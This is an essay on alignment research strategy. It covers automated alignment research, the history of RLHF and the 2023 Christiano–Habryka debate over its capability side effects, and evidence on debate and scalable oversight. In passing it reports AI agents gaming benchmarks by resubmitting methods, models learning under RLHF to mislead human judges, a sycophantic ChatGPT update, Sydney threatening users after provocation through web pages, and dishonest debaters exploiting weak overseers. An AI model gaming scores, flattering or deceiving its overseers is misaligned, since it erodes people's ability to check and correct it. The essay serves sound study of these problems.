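Automated research helps only if people can tell whether it is good. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks evaluating the research may be a basic obstacle even if AI systems can do it and are not secretly working against their developers. If people can't distinguish good research from bad, they can't train a system to do good research, and they can't know when to trust it.

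Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number has gone up, as it did for Chen's agents. In ordinary experimental science, people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can correct their judgments. Conceptual research, such as working out an overall safety strategy, may have no such test before somebody has to rely on it. People can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith thinks they have a weak record of settling such questions.

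He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, and expects this to help with the rest. Many automated researchers could test ways of checking harder work, for example by splitting one difficult judgement into several easier ones. Companies will also want to solve similar problems to automate other sciences, though he warns that they may solve them too late.

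Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without intending to mislead anyone. If developers train a system to win human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they share the same training.

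Shared mistakes can make a large body of evidence much weaker than it looks. Suppose a model is dangerous only if ten studies of it are all wrong, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a one in twenty chance of being false, and are all wrong if it is false, the chance is at least one in twenty.

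Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers would miss such errors. Chen and colleagues looked for deliberate cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Cheating may have been more common than this count suggests, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

AI will probably speed up work that people can easily check first, and much of that work makes AI more capable rather than safer. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. The five capability areas average 6.45 out of 10 and the five safety areas 5.21, with alignment theory lowest at 4.04. These scores are rough because they combine the author's judgement with ratings from several chatbots.

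A commenter disagreed, because capability researchers will need to measure how well AI systems do on tasks that take weeks or months, while many alignment researchers can keep using short tasks. But if the ratings are right, waiting is riskier than the simple calculation implies. The systems people are waiting for would speed up AI development, and so bring the deadline closer, before they could do much of the alignment work.

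### Which unblocking work to do now

Routine tools and code have lost the most value. A library that saves its users a week of programming is worth little if an agent can write a replacement in an afternoon. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents do this kind of engineering with almost no help. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where its staff help them fix experiments, and that one team has stopped holding these sessions. Neither source tested agents on infrastructure that a whole field shares for years. Other bottlenecks depend on more than code, such as parts for a microscope or people to provide human judgements.

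Ways of checking results should become more valuable if AI systems produce more results than people can check. Suppose agents produce 40 results a month and people can check four. Doubling the agents' output would still leave downstream researchers with four checked results a month, while a tool that halved the time for each check would give them eight. Carlsmith and Bowkis give good reasons to expect a shortage of checking in alignment, but they don't show how severe it will be.

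The case for test sets has more experimental support. Chen's agents could improve only what somebody had turned into a benchmark, and they needed several benchmarks for each fault. Chen and colleagues expect their approach to fail on new or rare faults that have no benchmark. They suggest that AI could help by turning a few examples of a new fault into a test. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a hidden flaw in a measure designed by AI would affect all the research that used it. Test sets also go out of date, because they eventually become too easy for better models.

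The case for clear problem statements is supported mostly by argument. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, claims that the main bottleneck in alignment is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. In March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. He later graded the persona paper for Kirgis and colleagues, and that paper's failure is consistent with his forecast.

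*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly argues that AI systems can take a subject further if people already understand part of it, so work that would take people alone decades to finish may still be worth starting. A commenter on the additive and multiplicative models gives the theory work of the Alignment Research Center as a possible example. A few years of human effort might turn its problems from ones that AI can hardly speed up into ones that AI can speed up easily.

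Chen's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since 30 written ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results. But those ideas were proposed solutions to problems that could already be scored. A precise definition might help much more with a problem that nobody yet knows how to score.

A team that can't tell whether its project is routine can give it to existing agents before starting work itself. Each of Kirgis and colleagues' main attempts used less than $1,500 of model time. If the agents deliver a tool that passes its users' checks, nobody needs to spend a year building it. If they fail, the attempt may show which part of the job still needs people.

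## Side effects on AI capabilities, and the case of RLHF

Safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful or profitable can bring the deadline closer. These side effects are hard to avoid in unblocking work, because results that many researchers can use are usually useful to product teams too.

### The order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people against them. The order in which the two arrive matters more than how soon they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 12, leaving people unprotected for two years. If faster science brings both forward by three years, the gap is still two years. If it brings only the defence forward by three years, the defence arrives a year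 before the danger.

By this standard, a side effect doesn't rule a project out. A project that brings the defence forward by a year and the danger by a month still shortens the unprotected period by eleven months. But the two figures are hard to estimate. A reader of Soares's *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways research might advance alignment haven't happened yet. So people can argue for almost any answer, and they tend to conclude that their own work does good.

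Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter rule in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They ask safety researchers to minimize capability side effects and to improve safety relative to general capabilities, rather than improving both together. Their checklist includes a question about whether a project advances any of a long list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.

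RLHF fails this test, since developers use it to make models helpful and good at following instructions. Christiano worked on it anyway, and defended the decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 forum post. He warns that alignment researchers who avoid every problem whose solution would make AI useful may end up doing no engineering, and would then struggle to implement their later proposals. He also thinks that RLHF adds little to the abilities that make a system dangerous, and that it affects the danger indirectly, by making AI systems more useful.

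### What Christiano wanted to unblock

RLHF has three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs from a model and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If output A scores one point higher than output B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent if the lead is two points. In the last step, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model can score millions of outputs, so developers need far fewer human judgements than if people rated each one.

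Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and expected simple versions of it to run into two problems. People find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system might behave well throughout training and then do something disastrous too quickly for anyone to correct. He wanted researchers to work on remedies for both. In one remedy, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, and developers then train a new system on the combined answers. In another, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

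Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more boring reasons. They had little interest in how the method might eventually fail because they didn't expect it to get that far. Nobody could build the fixes either, since those also require training on expensive evaluations. Christiano says he worked on RLHF to "facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

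Two bottlenecks were therefore involved. Researchers lacked a working technique that amplification and debate could build on, and they lacked a demonstration that the whole approach was practical. He gives several further reasons why the harder problems had to wait:

- It is difficult to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has implemented, especially while models have plenty of ordinary faults.
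- Researchers can argue about how RLHF will fail, but they learn more by building a system and studying it.
- Much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF would solve if it needed few enough human judgements. Finding out whether it did would show which of that research was still necessary.
- People who have turned one theoretical idea into a working system are better placed to do it with the next, even if the next idea is very different.

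The last of these is a benefit of training, not of time gained.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano began full-time work at OpenAI in 2017. He considered simulating the human judgements with a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would make a more compelling demonstration. The first paper appeared that June, with co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind. In its best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

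Christiano wanted a version of RLHF for language models by the middle of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic. An early attempt with an older type of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, keen to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and in 2018 he set up a larger team to work on language models. The team did not finish its first RLHF project until 2019, partly because it also had to build the software for working with large models.

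Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. A second project, on summarising text, produced results that Christiano thought were good enough for a product. Some of the team started to apply the method to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led. Others studied simple tasks in which people needed AI help to judge the answer. Christiano returned to theory at the start of 2021.

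Lowe's group published InstructGPT in early 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon afterwards, recommended the work even to readers who cared only about capabilities, because the same performance now took about a hundredth of the parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

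### The dispute of 2023

Christiano's post appeared while ChatGPT was still growing at this rate. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He said it would become more important, but by then it would also be more certain that others would have developed it anyway. He added that safety researchers should expect to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because they are few and are not trying to cause it.

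Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

The two men also disagreed about replaceability. Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but Irving had worked on it, so it isn't an independent case either.

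Christiano answered that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He said his team had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and that someone else would have done so once it did. In his account, John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, led the team behind ChatGPT and would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

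Habryka also recalled people saying earlier that a lack of RLHF couldn't be holding back commercial products, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would be working on it. He said he might be misremembering the details. But if nobody else was working on RLHF, Christiano's team was also harder to replace. A lack of rivals can mean that a result has little commercial value or that companies have overlooked it, and anyone judging a side effect has to decide which explanation is right.

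### From dollars to weeks

Christiano thought $10 billion was far too much to attribute to one product. If OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and GPT-3 each got credit on the same scale, the effects would add up to many times the actual variation in AI investment. He suggested asking how much investment the product had brought forward, and by how long.

Habryka explained that he was using a broad definition of AI investment, which put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. He thought the total could easily have been 50 per cent higher or lower, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. By that estimate, product performance accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that amount.

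Christiano no longer found the claim unreasonable when measured against such a large total, and he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He also withdrew part of his objection, because he had wrongly assumed that independent effects simply add up. If investment varies by about $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

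They then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

| Who | Cause | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5 per cent rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The first figure comes from a footnote Christiano added long after the post, and he calls it a wild guess. He puts himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. A 0.3 per cent speedup over four years is a little more than four days.

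The release of ChatGPT is the only event that both men estimated, and their figures differ by a factor of 2 to 16. Habryka's is higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment does, making each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

Both figures estimate the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, but Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about the effect of RLHF than about that of ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT's impact would have been very similar without RLHF, so RLHF's share of his one to four weeks must be small.

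How much it matters to lose a few weeks depends partly on the size of the field. The earlier tool added ten researcher-years of work before the deadline. Its 40 users do 50 researcher-years of work a year, so a deadline that came ten weeks sooner would cancel the gain. If the field has grown to 400 people by then, one week would be enough. Soares would add that extra people can't make up the weeks lost from serial work.

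However, the field may grow because progress in AI alarms people. If ChatGPT and everything that follows from it come a week early, including the alarm, then the 400 people also start a week early. The field then loses a week from its beginning, when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Christiano relies on this when he writes that bringing such an awakening forward by a week did no major harm, since so little work on AI risk happened in any week of 2018. The loss from the same shift can therefore differ tenfold, depending on whether the field grows in response to AI progress or simply as time passes.

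### Whether supervised training would have done

The main substitute for RLHF was supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate examples of good answers. If supervised fine-tuning would have produced almost the same chatbot, RLHF had almost no side effect, no matter who invented it. Christiano believed it would have. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation with the public and made it easy to use, which let people discover how much language models had improved. He thought people would have discovered this at the latest with GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT.

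Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce. RLHF also gives developers finer control, for example to make a chatbot avoid controversial statements, which earlier chatbots often failed to do.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning with a reward model, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the difference was real but modest. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT better on the day it came out.

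The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including the data. More importantly, the examples that text-davinci-002 imitated included model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Some researchers call this a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. So the substitute Christiano had in mind also learned from human judgements of a model's answers, and might have come later if nobody had shown that using such judgements was practical.

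A second piece of evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some early users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that a company using the next best technique had made a product that wasn't commercially viable, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

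Another commenter thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an earlier Google model did not, although neither had gone through RLHF. Gwern mentioned that Sydney also differed in reading web pages, so users could publish text designed to provoke it. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns. This supports Christiano's view that companies can cover up such faults by cruder means, at least for a while, though the limit also made the product worse.

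Bing is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, because it is a single product and the account of its training is a guess. But it shows why average quality is the wrong way to judge a substitute for RLHF. Even if two chatbots answer ordinary questions about equally well, a company may be able to release only the one that rarely embarrasses it. RLHF may have improved the worst answers more than typical ones, in which case side-by-side tests would understate its commercial value.

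### If RLHF would have come anyway

Christiano claimed in his post that others would have developed RLHF without him. One reader said that, if so, his work did no good either. Christiano replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters", and that most effects in science and engineering are of this kind.

His reply defends the benefit, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, the world gained two years of research on its flaws and two years of better products. If they brought it forward by only a week, both effects were very small. Replaceability limits the benefit and the harm to the time gained, so by itself it can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Anyone who thinks it removes the harm but not the benefit has to explain why.

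One explanation is Christiano's remark that his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially. The benefit and the harm can begin at different times. Suppose alignment researchers could use RLHF from 2017, but products had no use for it until language models became good enough in 2022. If others would have developed it in 2021, then developing it in 2017 gave researchers four more years to use it without speeding up products.

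This depends on researchers being able to use the early years, and Christiano concedes that much of the follow-up work did not go well with the models of the time. He had expected debate and methods for splitting up questions to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He now thinks they needed models about a hundred times as large. So the argument against his work that he finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models.

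The concession makes a large difference to the time gained. In this table, 2022 stands for the year in which models became good enough, both for products and for the more demanding kind of research:

| Others would have had RLHF in | Gain for research that could start in 2017 | Gain for research that needed the models of 2022 | Gain for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
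| 2023 | 6 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2024 | 7 years | 2 years | 2 years |

For research that needed large models, the gain equals the gain for products in every row. The early years were slack for this research, so Christiano's argument that the two gains differ fails here. It still holds for work that didn't need large models, such as learning how to collect reliable judgements or showing sceptics that the approach was practical.

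Christiano also replied that the work took a different form, and this point doesn't depend on the dates. He wanted to steer developers towards a clean method whose reward they can change, rather than a collection of tricks that leave nothing to adjust. If a field keeps the first version that works, this difference can last long after the baseline date.

Some critics think the different form was worse. They would have preferred developers to stay with models that only predict text, which they consider less likely to pursue goals of their own. Christiano disputes that such models are safer at a given level of usefulness. He also says it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of applying reinforcement learning to language models. If he is right about that, avoiding RLHF would at most have delayed the outcome these critics object to.

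Another suggestion was that safety researchers could study the problems RLHF doesn't solve and leave RLHF itself to companies that want to sell chatbots, since they have to get it working anyway. This would have been sound advice by 2022, but it was less useful in 2017, when few people believed the method was practical and there was no working system whose problems researchers could study.

### Whether small accelerations grow

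*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano's post, claims that an estimate like his, of a few days, misses most of the harm because AI progress speeds up further progress, so a small advance now should lead to a much larger one later. It also warns that many small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano does, and asks for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety.

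Shah, who by then worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that steady exponential growth adds nothing to the time gained. Suppose that capabilities C grow at a constant rate k, so that C = C₀e^(kt). An invention that raises them by a fraction x brings every later level forward by

ln(1 + x) / k.

If capabilities double each year, a rise of 1 per cent brings the dangerous level about five days closer, whether the rise happens ten years before that level is reached or one. A commenter defending the post gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total, so its growth doesn't bring the date any closer.

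Another commenter wondered whether the claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. In the simplest such model, a 1 per cent rise saves about 1 per cent of the time remaining, which is 36 days when ten years remain and less than four days when one year remains. Early advances save more time in this model, but only because others would have needed longer to make the same advance. Shah's rule still holds. An invention brings the deadline forward by exactly the time others would have taken to get equally far, as long as the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got.

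The harm from an invention can exceed its original head start if the invention changes the pace of development itself. For example, a large company may enter the race after seeing a chatbot succeed, then go on spending for years. Habryka worried most about this part of his case. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing laboratories, and that their race would make regulation harder.

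Christiano also argues that holding back useful techniques is less effective than it seems. If developers avoid RLHF, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress is faster and more abrupt once they realize what it can do. He would much rather that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer who has spent only $1 billion can still scale up quickly. He expects this faster progress later to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

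*Don't accelerate* replies that nobody can distinguish between revealing hidden abilities and creating new ones. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. A small group of enthusiasts used it for a few years before it became widely known, and laboratories then began to train models to do it. The post claims that this delay slowed progress drastically, though Shah asked for evidence. A commenter suggested that revealing an ability early is clearly good only if others would almost certainly reveal it anyway, and if the early demonstration doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries, a condition that ChatGPT didn't meet.

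### Where the project ends

All these estimates also depend on how much of OpenAI's work counts as part of the RLHF project. Christiano thinks the strongest criticism of safety researchers at OpenAI is that they helped train large language models, and that RLHF matters much less by comparison. But Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, has since confirmed that OpenAI scaled up its language models partly to use RLHF on them. In that case, some of the effect of GPT-2 and GPT-3 should be attributed to the safety agenda, and a few days is too low an estimate for the whole agenda, even if it is right for Christiano's own contribution.

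*What just happened?* argues more generally that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the last decade and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety, and that the line between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning. The claim about their influence is plausible for RLHF, but it doesn't establish how much they sped up AI progress, because Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, and according to Christiano, the first GPT model also had nothing to do with alignment.

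### What RLHF does now

The 2023 survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* described RLHF as the central way to fine-tune the most advanced language models. RLHF's role has narrowed since then. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He wrote that it measures what looks good to people, and that a model trained on it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards for open-ended tasks.

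Developers have since found real rewards for some other tasks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. For more general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences. AI systems have also taken over much of the judging from people, as Christiano had expected they might. RLHF in the narrow sense is now one of several training stages.

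RLHF still has a known weakness, which is that it can reward a model for saying what people like to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have made the problem worse.

In 2017 people could only argue about whether such failures would happen. RLHF has since let researchers measure them, as Christiano hoped it would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After RLHF the model was not right more often, but it was better at convincing them that it was right. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming ones.

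### Whether debate has delivered

The methods that RLHF was meant to make possible have produced useful results in tests, but they came late. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid humans 63 per cent of the time, though it also reported bugs that weren't there. This is close to what Christiano wanted, since an AI system is helping people judge another system's work.

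The most encouraging test of debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. A weaker AI model acting as judge improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

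The judges in this experiment lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote it to them. A judge who can't follow an argument at all is in a worse position. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on questions for which the debaters had no hidden text to reveal (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). On those questions, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

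More recent work suggests that these methods get weaker as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rates both the way chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. With the same gap, the overseer succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debate and less than 14 per cent in three other games. These are toy games, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the percentages.

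Another weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that the honest one can't find the mistake in a reasonable time. Theory has made some progress on this. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and Irving, who was by then at the UK AI Security Institute, published a new form of debate and proved that the honest side can win it without much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the debaters' probability estimates, and nobody knows how often that is true of real questions.

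Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan still relies on such methods for systems whose work people can't judge unaided. But Bowkis and colleagues' warning about errors that reviewers miss suggests that one of the problems Christiano set out to solve is still open. RLHF removed an obstacle to research on debate and AI assistance, but that research has not yet produced a dependable way to oversee systems much more capable than the overseer.

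The main experiments on debate came seven years after the first RLHF paper and used chat models from 2023 and 2024, so they would probably have come at about the same time even if RLHF had been invented in 2021. But the early start gave Irving and others several years of experience with RLHF, which may have been its most lasting benefit to research on debate.

Further work on RLHF is harder to justify as unblocking research. Christiano says that improving it does not automatically count as alignment, and favours projects on specific failures, such as models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers. Companies would welcome a technique that halved the number of human judgements RLHF needs, but few alignment researchers are still waiting for one.
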